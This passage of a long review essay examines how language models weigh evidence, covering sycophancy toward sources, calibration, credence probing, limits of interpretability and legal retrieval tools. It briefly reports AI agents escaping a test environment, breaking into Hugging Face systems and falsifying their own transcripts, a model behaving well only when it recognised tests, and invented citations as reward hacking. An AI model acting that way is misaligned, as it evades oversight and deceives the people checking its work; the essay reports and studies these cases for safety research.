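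When the source's stated accuracy, *r*, is 25%, the source is guessing, so its suggestion of option X should not change the model's log odds for X. Below 25%, the suggestion is evidence against X. But Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B moved towards X even when the stated accuracy was 25% or zero. Raising the accuracy from 5% to 95% should add 5.89 to the change in log odds, but it added 1.46 for Qwen and 0.40 for Gemma.

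The researchers also attributed suggestions to various people and to the user's dog. "My dog thinks the answer is (X)" raised the log odds of X by at least 2, which multiplies the odds by more than seven. Even a suggestion from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" raised the log odds by 0.44. The models could lower the odds of X when a professor stated that X was not the answer, but they did not treat a suggestion of X from a malicious source as evidence against it.

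These models are very small, and larger ones may well do better. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) also gives more favourable evidence on the direction of the effect. It found that models follow a false claim more often as the source's stated accuracy rises, and that they give particular weight to what looks like the official result of a lookup tool. But a model can respond in the right direction and still far too weakly, as Qwen did.

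### Updates of the wrong size

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) used evidence from real biology. A typical hypothesis was that a certain drug lowers the activity of a certain gene in one line of cancer cells. The model saw up to 16 published results about related drugs, genes or cells, one at a time, and after each it stated the probability that the hypothesis was right. An experiment that the model never saw determined the correct answer.

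The researchers measured each update in *decibans*, a logarithmic scale on which adding 10 decibans multiplies the odds by ten. The negative allergy test is worth about −9 decibans. They checked the updates against what turned out to be true. Among hypotheses that a model had found equally likely beforehand, those it raised by 10 decibans should have ten times the odds of being true as those it left unchanged. The slope β, which summarises this comparison, is 1 if the updates are the right size and less than 1 if they are too large.

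Every model had a slope below 1, meaning that it overreacted to the evidence. When Qwen3-30B-A3B answered without written reasoning, its slope was 0.13, so its updates were about eight times too large. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol overreacted less. Both could rank likely hypotheses above unlikely ones, but their probabilities were no more accurate overall than a constant guess of 50%.

Rewarding Qwen3 for accurate probabilities raised its slope to 0.89, close enough to 1 that the difference could be chance. But a version trained in another way had the most accurate probabilities and a slope of only 0.41. A developer who checked only the accuracy of the final probabilities would have preferred the model that was worse at weighing each result.

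Models can overreact to results and also underreact to reliability. In both cases, the models respond to the content of the evidence and make too little allowance for how reliable it is.

### When nobody agrees on the prior

The allergy example has a right answer because it specifies the prior odds and the likelihood ratio. For most real questions, nobody can supply either number. Two experts could reasonably disagree about how likely a company would be to issue a particular press release if its drug didn't work, so a verdict that the model gave the release the wrong weight may only mean that the model's estimate differs from the examiner's. Guo and colleagues avoided this problem by stating the source's accuracy, and Igoe and colleagues by using thousands of hypotheses with known outcomes, but someone with a single question about a single document can do neither.

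The usual reply is that a model's probabilities must still fit together, whatever prior it starts from. In the allergy example, the doctor's starting odds imply that the test will come back positive 11 times in 15. The average of the two possible later beliefs, weighted by how likely each is, must then equal the current one:

11/15 × 97% + 4/15 × 33% = 80%

A model contradicts itself if its current belief differs from the average of the beliefs it would hold after each possible piece of evidence, weighted by how likely it thinks each piece is. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven frontier models on this law of total probability and found that their consistency varied about 4.5-fold. Persistent inconsistency was also a sign that the model's answer was wrong. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) applies a more general test from the mathematician Bruno de Finetti. A set of probabilities is consistent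 if and only if no combination of bets priced at those probabilities is certain to lose money, and the size of the certain loss measures the inconsistency. Calculating this loss requires neither the correct answers nor an agreed prior.

Under the *martingale property*, which applies the same idea to beliefs over time, nobody should be able to predict the direction of a belief's next change from the belief itself. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a version of this property on models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. They showed each model 50 tosses of a simulated coin and had it continue the sequence. Invented tosses add no information about the coin, so the model's average prediction should not drift. Over 25 invented tosses, most models passed, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100, drift was more common. The researchers concluded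 that the models were not learning from their input in a Bayesian way, though all of those models are now old.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the property into a measure for ordinary reasoning. A second model rated how strongly each step of a chain of thought supported a conclusion, and the researchers fitted

change in belief = M × earlier belief + constant + error

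A positive M means that beliefs that start high tend to rise further than those that start low, as happens when someone reasons mainly to confirm a first impression. M was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject that used a chain of thought. On forecasting questions, predictions tended to be less accurate when M was further from zero. The experiment concerned the models' own reasoning, so it doesn't show how they would have weighed a new document.

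The allergy example shows that a consistency test can miss serious errors. If many patients have different prior probabilities, the model that copies the allergy test has an M of −2/9, because its high beliefs tend to fall and its low ones tend to rise. The model that ignores the allergy test never changes its belief, so its M is zero, as it is for Bayes' rule. Consistency tests can therefore expose some bad weighing, but a model that disregards every document can pass them.

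An apparent failure can also come from the measurement. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that inconsistent reports may come from inconsistent beliefs or from a method that fails to convey them. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) describes a simple case in which a model reports 100% at the start, so supporting evidence cannot raise the number and nobody can tell whether the evidence had any influence.

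### Reading a degree of belief from the activations

Internal methods might avoid relying on unreliable reports by reading the model's *credence*, or degree of belief, directly. An investigator would want to measure it before and after the model receives the evidence. The heads and directions that favour context or memory don't provide this measurement, since they affect which source the model follows, not how probable it finds a claim.

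*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) comes close to showing whether a model gave evidence the right weight. It studied models that choose flights for a user and learn the user's preferences from feedback, including one trained on the choices of an ideal Bayesian assistant. The researchers subtracted the model's activations at one round of feedback from those at the next, and trained a probe to predict from the difference how far the ideal assistant's belief had moved. The predictions correlated with the true changes at 0.59. But the researchers could not tell from the probes whether the model used this belief to choose flights.

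In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) used probes to estimate how strongly 12 models believed statements about cities, medicines and words. They also probed sentences of the form "Given x, P" to estimate how strongly a model would believe P if x were true. At most 0.21% of the pairs they checked satisfied the relevant laws of probability exactly, but the typical correction needed to satisfy them was small, between 1.5 and 6.2 percentage points depending on the subject. The researchers describe the numbers as estimates of credence, not direct observations of it. The probes also may not show how a model would respond to a document that reports x, because reading such a document is different from reading a sentence that begins "Given x".

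For such a reading to count as a belief, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements:

- *Accuracy*: the readings are mostly right on questions where we expect the model to know the answer.
- *Coherence*: they roughly obey the laws of logic and probability, and rewording a sentence doesn't change them.
- *Uniformity*: the same method of reading works across different subjects.
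- *Use*: the model relies on the representation when it decides what to write.

A probe's accuracy alone is a poor guide to what it detects. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined a probe that identified true statements more than 80% of the time. When they added sentences containing "not", its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. A probe can also learn to detect a property that true statements usually have, such as being widely believed, rather than truth itself.

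To test whether the model weighed the evidence correctly in the allergy example, an investigator would first check that the reading falls from 80% to about 33% when the negative result arrives. If the investigator then patched the reading back to 80% and left the result in the input, the model should go back to treating the allergy as likely. Without the patching test, the reading would show only that the model encodes the probability, not that it uses it.

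Even a genuine credence doesn't show how firmly the model holds it. If two people start with no view about a coin, and one sees one head in two tosses while the other sees twenty in forty, both should put the chance of heads at 50%. After one more head, the first should move to 60% and the second only to 51%. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this firmness in nine open models with up to 397 billion parameters. They gave each model evidence about a coin, added new tosses, and used the change in its credence to calculate how many tosses its earlier belief was worth.

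A model should give a record of 64 tosses the weight of 64 tosses, whether it sees every toss or only the totals. Depending on the model, the full record got the weight of 20 to 53 tosses, and the totals got the weight of 9 to 151. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. When the models first wrote down the counts as part of their reasoning, they gave both forms the weight of 58 to 67 tosses. The difference between the two forms matters for any system that condenses a long record before a model reads it, because the model may give the same answer from the summary as from the full record, but a different one after the next result comes in.

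The researchers also changed some models' activations so that their predictions matched those of a model that had read a record. In two models with 8 billion parameters, sixteen new tosses removed the implanted belief, while an unrelated passage of the same length left it in place. The change had produced the right prediction, but not the resistance to new evidence that reading a real record would have produced. Similarly, an investigator who read a credence of one third from a model's activations after the allergy test would have to supply a second test result and read the activations again to learn how much weight the model had given the first.

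## The argument that internal checks cannot yet confirm evidence use

Investigators with full access to a model can read its activations, patch them and map some of the influences between them. For an ordinary answer that agrees with both the document and the model's memory, they still can't establish which one produced it. One can argue that this follows from the general state of the methods:

1. To confirm that a model used a document, an investigator must identify the computation that produced the answer, and not merely one that fits it.
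2. Current internal methods often allow several incompatible accounts of a computation, or cover only part of it.
3. Outside specially built tests, nobody has an independent record of how the model reached its answer.
4. So no current internal method can confirm evidence use on its own.

The argument concerns the claim that the answer came from the document by an identified causal route. It does not concern counterfactual dependence, which an investigator can test from outside the model. The argument would be weak if it showed only that the methods often go wrong, because some of their results would still be correct. It also needs the point that, without an independent record, nobody can tell which results those are.

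### Whether anyone needs the true computation

*Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical paper on mechanistic interpretability, warns against "just-so" stories that have nothing to do with a model's internal workings. Such stories are risky because two computations can agree on every tested case and differ on the next one. Suppose a model recommends no change of treatment for fifty patients with normal potassium levels. It may have read each level, or it may recommend no change whenever a record looks routine. Both explanations fit all fifty answers, but they predict different answers for a patient with a dangerously high level.

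A practical person might reply that the hospital can do without the true computation if it has predictions that hold within stated bounds, such as one version of the model, one type of record and potassium levels from 2.5 to 7. If the hospital varies potassium across that range in many records and the recommendation changes as it should, the hospital has most of what it wants without knowing which attention heads produced the change.

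This reply is adequate for many purposes, but it defends a different claim from the original. The hospital learns that answers of this kind respond properly to the record, but still doesn't know whether this morning's answer came from it. That isn't enough for some decisions. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, notes that the law requires mortgage assessments to be explainable, and a rejected applicant would presumably want the reason for that particular rejection.

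The bounds can also fail without anyone noticing. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from its activations, misaligned behaviour appeared about 8% of the time. A review of the post, *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, objects that the post gives no way to notice when a measure has stopped tracking what it is supposed to track. Someone relying on bounded predictions about document use would have the same problem.

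### Findings from networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. Parts of the salmon's brain appeared to respond to the emotions in the photographs. The scan covered so many points that some seemed to respond by chance, and the analysis did not correct for this.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows that the same thing can happen with language models. The researchers replaced the trained weights of BERT, a small model, with random numbers. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and looked in its activations for signs of whether each review was positive. Several measurements correlated with the right answer, and a probe predicted it better than chance.

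The correlations had the same cause as the salmon result, because the researchers had deliberately checked many measurements without correcting for how many they checked. The probe, however, succeeded because a random network still turns different words into different numbers, and some of those differences remain after all its layers. The probe can learn to predict sentiment from them, even though the network has computed nothing about sentiment. In the same way, a probe might recover "Berlin" from a random network that had received the page about Germany, even though that network couldn't use the page to answer anything.

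The proposed remedy is to run the same analysis on randomised copies of the network. If B is the number of copies, then

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the trained model) / (B + 1)

A small p means that a random network would rarely produce a result this good. If 3 of 100 copies matched the trained model, p would be 4/101, or about 0.04. p can fall just below 0.05 with only 20 copies, so the test need not require much compute.

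The researchers applied it to BERT using 100 random copies. Every layer of the trained model predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. When they tested whether the activations encoded parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies. A third test, on another small model, Pythia-160M, measured how well the locations of places could be predicted from their names. The vectors for the words alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. So the model had learned something about geography, but much less than the raw score suggested.

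Beating a random network shows that training made a difference, but the explanation may still be wrong. The paper therefore recommends other comparisons, such as randomising only some of the layers or using a partly trained version of the model. To test for evidence use, one could run the same trained model with a relevant page and with an irrelevant one. A supposed sign of reliance on the page would be worthless if it also appeared with the irrelevant page. The paper also recommends that researchers state how uncertain their explanations are and report all the explanations that fit equally well instead of picking one.

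### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if the available data could single out its value. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual standards for mechanistic explanations single out one explanation. They used a network small enough to search thoroughly, with two inputs and two layers of three units. It had learned *XOR*, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1.

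There are several ways to compute XOR. One procedure checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs aren't both 1. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and answers 1 if either holds. The two procedures give the same answers but go through different intermediate steps.

Méloux and colleagues first looked for parts of the network that could do the task on their own. They found 85, with an average of about 536 possible interpretations of what each part's units computed. They then took two candidate procedures and searched for units whose states matched each procedure's intermediate steps. This test was stricter because patching those units also had to change the output exactly as the procedure predicted. The search still found 159 perfect matches, including some for each procedure, so neither the procedure nor its location in the network was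 unique.

The problem was worse in larger networks. As the layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations found by the first method rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but not to one. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't settle the matter either.

These networks are tiny. A language model has far more parts, which allow more explanations, but it also accepts far more inputs, which give researchers more chances to tell explanations apart. Méloux and colleagues think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why. They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

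### A translation that does the model's work

Causal abstraction is the theory behind the stricter of these tests. Under this theory, a procedure describes a network if changing a step in the procedure always has the same effect on the output as changing the matching part of the network's activations. Applying the theory requires a map that translates activations into steps. Researchers usually allow only linear maps, like the single direction that Minder's team used to switch a model between using context and using memory, but the theory's definition doesn't require linearity.

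Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without such a restriction, and under some technical assumptions, any procedure for a task can fit any network that performs the task, so passing the test is uninformative. The main assumptions are that the activations at each layer preserve all the information in the input, and that for any given output, each layer has some activation that would produce it.

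Suppose a model copies a capital city from the page, but an investigator suspects that it recalls the capital, compares it with the page and follows the page only if they disagree. Both procedures give the same answers. Since every input leaves a different activation, a sufficiently flexible map can identify which page the model read, check it against the true capital and label the activation "agrees" or "disagrees". If the investigator then changes "disagrees" to "agrees", the map produces an activation that makes the model give the true capital, as the suspected procedure requires. Every test succeeds even though the comparison takes place in the map and the model only copies.

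The effect also occurs in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters on sentences in which one named person gives something to another, and the model has to name the recipient. They proposed a procedure based on the order of the names and trained flexible maps to fit it to the models. The flexible maps fitted perfectly even when the models had random weights and couldn't do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect fit only when the model had finished training.

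Restricting the maps therefore helps, and the proof doesn't undermine results such as the direction that Minder's team found. But there is evidence that models encode some concepts non-linearly, and linear maps would miss these. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow. The proof shows that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data and apply it to new inputs. An explanation that keeps working on unfamiliar inputs is therefore more credible than one that only fits the original examples.

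### Ruling explanations out

Researchers can respond to ambiguity by running more tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes a simple case in which a network copies its input, X, into two internal units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. The possible explanations are that the network works through A, through B or through both.

| Test | Actual output | Predicted if only A matters | Predicted if only B matters | Predicted if both matter |
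|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X = 0, with A forced to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X = 0, with B forced to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Ordinary inputs can't separate the explanations, and choosing the simplest would leave A and B tied. Forcing each unit to 1 eliminates both of the simpler explanations. Adding tests can only reduce the number of explanations that fit perfectly, so later tests may resolve an ambiguity that earlier ones left open.

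The difficulty is knowing which tests to run. In this example, someone already knew where the two routes were. In a large model, a second route may operate only in certain contexts, and other components may take over when a researcher disables one. Attribution graphs also leave part of the computation unexplained, and a rival explanation could lie there. Interventions are therefore good at eliminating a proposed explanation but much less good at showing that no other explanation remains.

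Agreement between methods can also help. In the rigged calculator case, a verbaliser and an attribution graph both indicated that the model had computed 491 before it called the tool. Suppose each method would wrongly indicate this in 20% of cases. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong in only 4% of cases, but if the mistakes always had the same cause, both would still be wrong in 20%. Both methods start from the same model's activations, so some shared mistakes are likely. Nobody has measured how many, but running both methods on cases with known answers would give an estimate.

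The claim that current methods leave several explanations open is therefore strongest for complete accounts of a computation. A few well-chosen interventions may be enough to settle a narrow question with two or three plausible answers, such as whether a particular sentence on the page affected which city the model named.

### Learning from cases with known answers

Even a complete recording of activations contains no marker of whether the model's answer came from the text it was given or from what it learned in training.

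Investigators often don't have the model's activations. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes how two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the incident, relying largely on about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. The agents had researched how to falsify these transcripts, and METR found small successful falsifications in roughly 7% of those it evaluated. As far as the published reports show, nobody examined the model's activations, and the investigators could not query the main model afterwards.

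Researchers can test internal methods by planting a cause in a model and checking whether the methods find it. In an Anthropic exercise, one team trained a model with a hidden goal and gave it to four other teams to investigate. According to the research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a team limited to ordinary queries failed to find the goal. In a later comparison of eight techniques, searching the training data and examining the model's internal features worked best. So internal methods can find a real cause, at least when researchers have planted it. The digest cautions that the way Anthropic trained the model made the cause easier to find than it would be in a real model, where behaviour may come from many scattered influences.

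Tests of evidence use have a similar limitation. Researchers usually know where an answer came from because they made sure only one source could supply it, so these tests leave out cases in which the document and the model's memory agree.

A hypothetical example shows how much weaker a probe's report can be as evidence in the new setting. Suppose a probe reports "page" for 90% of answers that came from the page and 20% of those that came from memory, a likelihood ratio of 4.5. If half of all answers come from the page, a report of "page" raises the probability from 50% to 82%. Now suppose that when page and memory agree, the probe reports "page" for 60% of answers from memory, because it partly detects that a relevant page is present. The ratio falls to 1.5 and the probability to 60%. The report looks the same in both settings, so its reader would still believe 82%.

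Testing internal readings on cases with known answers weakens the objection that nobody has a record, but doesn't remove it. Such tests can measure how strong the evidence from a reading is for cases like the ones tested. Someone still has to show that the case of interest is similar to those.

### Why influence is easier to show than exclusion

One good experiment is enough to show that a document influenced an answer. If an investigator changes only the potassium level in a record, from 4.1 to 6.1, and the model recommends a different treatment, then the level affected the recommendation. Later discoveries about the model might explain how this happened, but they wouldn't overturn that finding.

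To show that nothing else decided the answer, the investigator must account for every other possible influence, including the model's memory, its instructions, the wording of the question, and combinations of these. The model has far too many combinations of components to test them all, and testing components one at a time could miss cases where either of two routes is enough to produce the answer.

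*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes measuring a component's effect from locating a mechanism. The effect of a specified change to a specified component has one correct value, because the researcher controls both the model and the change. But a large effect doesn't establish that the mechanism is located in that component, since other components might do the same job. Searches for misbehaviour are similarly limited. Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, quotes Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, as optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little."

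An investigator who cannot exclude other influences can sometimes put an upper limit on them. Suppose the investigator makes 300 random changes to details of a prompt that should not matter, and the recommendation never changes. If 1% of such changes altered the recommendation, the chance of seeing no change in 300 trials would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The investigator can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%, but only for the kinds of change sampled. The test also puts no limit on the influence of memory, because editing the prompt does not change the model's weights.

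The strict claim that nothing else decided the answer is usually false. For example, a model needs what it learned in training to know that a potassium level of 6.1 is dangerous. A more reasonable claim is that the number came from the record. This is easy to accept when the test result is new, because the model could not have memorised it.

The argument's conclusion is therefore too strong if "use" means influence. Patching can provide good evidence that information from a page affected an answer, as long as the researcher checks that the patch did not activate a pathway that was previously inactive. The conclusion is much better supported if "use" means that the answer came from the page *instead of* from memory.

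### What the laboratories expect from interpretability

The two laboratories with the best-known interpretability teams have both moved away from trying to explain models completely. Google DeepMind's team announced its change in the December 2025 post by Nanda and colleagues. They wrote that near-complete reverse-engineering still felt "far out of reach", although they could not rule out that it would work with more time and investment. They also wrote that the field's practical successes had come from a very incomplete understanding of models.

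They now prefer to measure progress with *proxy tasks*, which are concrete tasks with a measurable result that stand in for the real goal. They came to this view after spending much of 2024 on *sparse autoencoders*, which break activations down into features that people can often name. They judged these mainly by how accurately a small number of features could reproduce the activations, and later concluded that this had taught them little about whether the method was useful. They also tested a prediction that probes built on such features would handle unfamiliar inputs better, and it proved largely false. In remarks quoted in the discussion *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda saw no realistic prospect of understanding models well enough to give the "robust guarantees" that some people want.

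Anthropic's team described a similar shift on 3 December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team now concentrates on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Another is the growing need to investigate misbehaviour, which often requires finding out which parts of the context drove a model's decision. This is close to asking whether the model used a given piece of evidence.

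Lindsey reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has been hard to obtain, but that translating internal activity into text has been easier. Anthropic already uses such tools in some of its monitors for deployed models, but the team judges them not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A monitor that misses some misbehaviour can still be useful, because other safeguards may catch it. Confirming the source of a single medical answer requires more reliability, because a mistake about that answer is a complete failure.

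### Researchers who still want a full explanation

Many researchers still pursue the older goal of reverse-engineering models. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 people worked full time on pragmatic interpretability. Its *Reverse engineering* page put the figure for reverse engineering at 100 to 200, and named Lee Sharkey, Atticus Geiger, David Bau and Chris Olah among those involved. The categories overlap, since Sharkey appears in both.

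One commenter on Google DeepMind's post argued that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity. The commenter said Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements.

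*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that if a team judges its methods by whether they beat simpler ones on a task, the methods that survive will be those that raise the score, whether or not they help anyone understand the model. It gives natural language autoencoders as an example, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the description may be invented. The complaint about tracing is fair for evidence use, because an investigator wants to know where a piece of information came from. But the autoencoders have some practical value, since they helped Anthropic's researchers find faulty training data.

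Those who want a full explanation have a good case when the aim is to rule out the use of memory. A method that explains two-thirds of a computation can't show that memory played no part in the remaining third. But even a complete explanation could still be wrong, since the results on XOR show that several complete explanations can fit the same network. Unlike neuroscientists, interpretability researchers can copy a model, change any part of it and rerun it as often as they like. For large models, though, they lack a way to find the changes that would tell the remaining explanations apart.

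## What this means for proposals to ground models in data

Developers have proposed several ways to tie a model's answers to data that people can inspect. Some add documents and citations to an existing model, or train it to follow what it reads. Others restrict what the model can see, or aim for a new kind of system that estimates how probable a statement is given the data. The proposals rely on different claims about how a model uses evidence, some much easier to check than others.

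### Retrieving documents and citing them

Legal research tools use retrieval-augmented generation to answer lawyers' questions, with links to the cases and statutes they found. *Legal RAG Hallucinations*, a version of a Stanford study, quotes one vendor, LexisNexis, as offering "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations".

A link shows where an answer came from only if the linked case affected the answer. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) calls this influence a critical assumption that nobody has verified. Published error rates instead measure whether the answer is right and the source supports it, which is easier to check.

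In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), the Stanford researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or wrongly claimed that a source supported it. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of their questions accurately, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered 42% accurately. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that the commercial tools in that study hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, and cites a separate study in which general-purpose models hallucinated at least 58% of the time.

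Those tests are now old, but newer ones also find many errors. Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law in the US states. The answer key came from a survey by government lawyers:

| System | Accuracy | "Yes" answers that were right | True "yes" cases found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "yes" | 50% | 50% | 100% |
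| Standard retrieval system | 66% | 57% | 81% |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA, a research tool | 83% | 76% | 87% |

Westlaw's tool answered "yes" so often that it did little better than a system that always answered "yes". For example, it said that Alaska may deduct food-stamp debts from unemployment payments and cited unrelated sections of the law. The researchers had to shorten the background they gave with each question to fit the tool's 300-character limit, which may have hurt its performance. They found that many of STARA's apparent mistakes were omissions by the government lawyers, and correcting these raised its accuracy to 92%. They didn't make the same correction for the commercial tools, so 92% is not comparable with the other figures.

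Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight research systems built from two search methods and four language models. Depending on the system and the body of law, between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one claim that the evidence contradicted or did not support. For the system with the fewest such claims on European data protection law, only 1.5% of claims were contradicted or unsupported, but its answers averaged 18 claims each, so 20% of answers contained at least one. Replacing its keyword search with the other search method, while keeping the same language model (GPT-5), raised that share to 36%.

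A perfect score would still not rule out post-rationalisation, and training does little to discourage it. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that even an invented citation looks as good as a real one to an evaluator who doesn't check it, and that most training and evaluation pipelines skip this check because it takes a lot of resources. In Khan and Bhuyan's tests, rewarding search agents for right answers did not make their citations measurably more faithful.

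Defenders of the design can reply that people make mistakes too. The government lawyers missed provisions that STARA found, and LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports a test in which AI tools were more accurate than lawyers at legal research. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, and LexisNexis did not take part in that test. beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) cautions that the Stanford study examined older versions of the products, but also notes an April 2026 ruling in which a US appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel.

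The best defense of these proposals is that a link is useful even if the source did not produce the answer, because the lawyer can read the source and see whether it supports the claim. The lawyer then doesn't need a truthful report of what the model used, but someone has to open the link, and often nobody does. *Commit or Abstain?* cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. Most of the earlier incidents came from consumer chatbots, and the count grows with the number of users, so it can't be used as an error rate for legal tools.

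### Training models to follow the page

Another proposal is to train the model to answer from the page even when the page contradicts its memory. The goal is counterfactual dependence, meaning that changing the page changes the answer. In *Context-DPO*, Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) built ConFiQA, a widely used test of this. They took well-known facts from Wikidata, a public database, had GPT-4 write an accurate passage about each one, and then used software to swap in false names. In one example, the footballer Bobby Moore becomes an American citizen and the president of the United States becomes Željko Komšić. When asked who leads the country Moore is a citizen of, a model that follows the passage answers "Željko Komšić", and a model that relies on memory answers "Charles III".

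The same material can train a model. Bi and colleagues paired each faithful answer, *f*, with a stubborn one from memory, *s*, and adjusted the model to minimise

loss = −average of ln σ(β ln[P(*f*)/P₀(*f*)] − β ln[P(*s*)/P₀(*s*)])

P is the probability that the model gives an answer during training, and P₀ is that probability before training. σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from where it started. The loss falls as the faithful answer gains probability relative to the stubborn one. On questions that needed a single fact, training with this loss raised the share of answers that followed the false passage from 24% to 74% for Qwen2-7B and from 36% to 70% for Llama-3-8B.

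*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) adds a reading of the model's activations. Its method, ProbeRAG, has three steps:

1. GPT-4o splits the passage into single statements, and software keeps the ones closest in meaning to the question.
2. A probe reads the model's activations for each statement and predicts whether it conflicts with the model's memory. Software puts markers around the statements that do.
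3. The researchers fine-tune the model with an extra penalty that shrinks as later tokens pay more attention to the marked statements.

These are the shares of ConFiQA questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered exactly as the false passage required:

| Method | One fact needed | Several facts, all false |
|---|---|---|
| No passage | 1.3% | 2.1% |
| Passage, no extra training | 49.0% | 22.5% |
| Context-DPO | 76.7% | 67.7% |
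| ProbeRAG | 91.7% | 87.7% |
| ProbeRAG without the probe | 86.4% | 79.3% |

Without a passage, models score close to zero because they would almost never give these false answers from memory. This makes ConFiQA a clean test of whether answers depend on the passage, at least when the passage and the model's memory conflict.

The probe helped, but most of the improvement remained without it. In another test, answers were slightly worse with a probe that gave random results than with no probe, so the probe's accuracy mattered. But the probe detects whether a statement conflicts with the model's memory before the model answers, so it can't show whether the model then used the statement. Greater attention wasn't a reliable sign of use either. As the researchers increased the penalty, attention to the marked statements kept rising, but accuracy peaked at a low penalty and then fell.

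### Obeying a false page

A model scores a point on ConFiQA each time it repeats a false statement from the passage it was given. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) uses the same false passages but counts the true answer as correct. On questions whose passages contain several false facts, Qwen2.5-7B answered 25.8% correctly without the passage and 8.1% with it.

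The paper's method, Knowledgeable-R1, rewards the model for true answers both with and without passages, and encourages it to keep an answer from memory when the passage is wrong. This raised the 8.1% to 37.3%. The researchers also compared the method with ordinary reinforcement learning on multi-step questions, according to whether the model's memory or the passage was right:

| | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Knowledgeable-R1 |
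|---|---|---|
| Memory right, passage wrong | 46.5% | 79.6% |
| Memory wrong, passage right | 72.2% | 69.1% |

The model became much better at resisting false passages and slightly worse at accepting correct ones. This tradeoff is good on this benchmark, where the false passages contradict famous facts, but it could be bad in a hospital, where the model might reject a correct test result because it is unusual.

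The two training methods teach the model to give opposite answers to the same input, and nothing in the passage shows which is right. A developer who knows that the documents are sound can reasonably train the model to follow them. If the documents might be false, the model has to give them the right weight, and that is harder to establish than whether its answers depend on them. Small models are poor at this weighting. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), three of them gave 2,350 answers after reading misleading passages. They repeated the planted answer in 59.6% of cases and gave the correct one from memory in 4.3%.

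Larger models won't necessarily be better at resisting misleading context. *When Context Misleads* (2026) found that larger Qwen3 models tended to be less resistant to misleading examples in the prompt. Bi and colleagues, however, had found that larger and newer models were less likely to follow false passages. The results may differ because worked examples, unlike false statements, encourage a model to copy a pattern.

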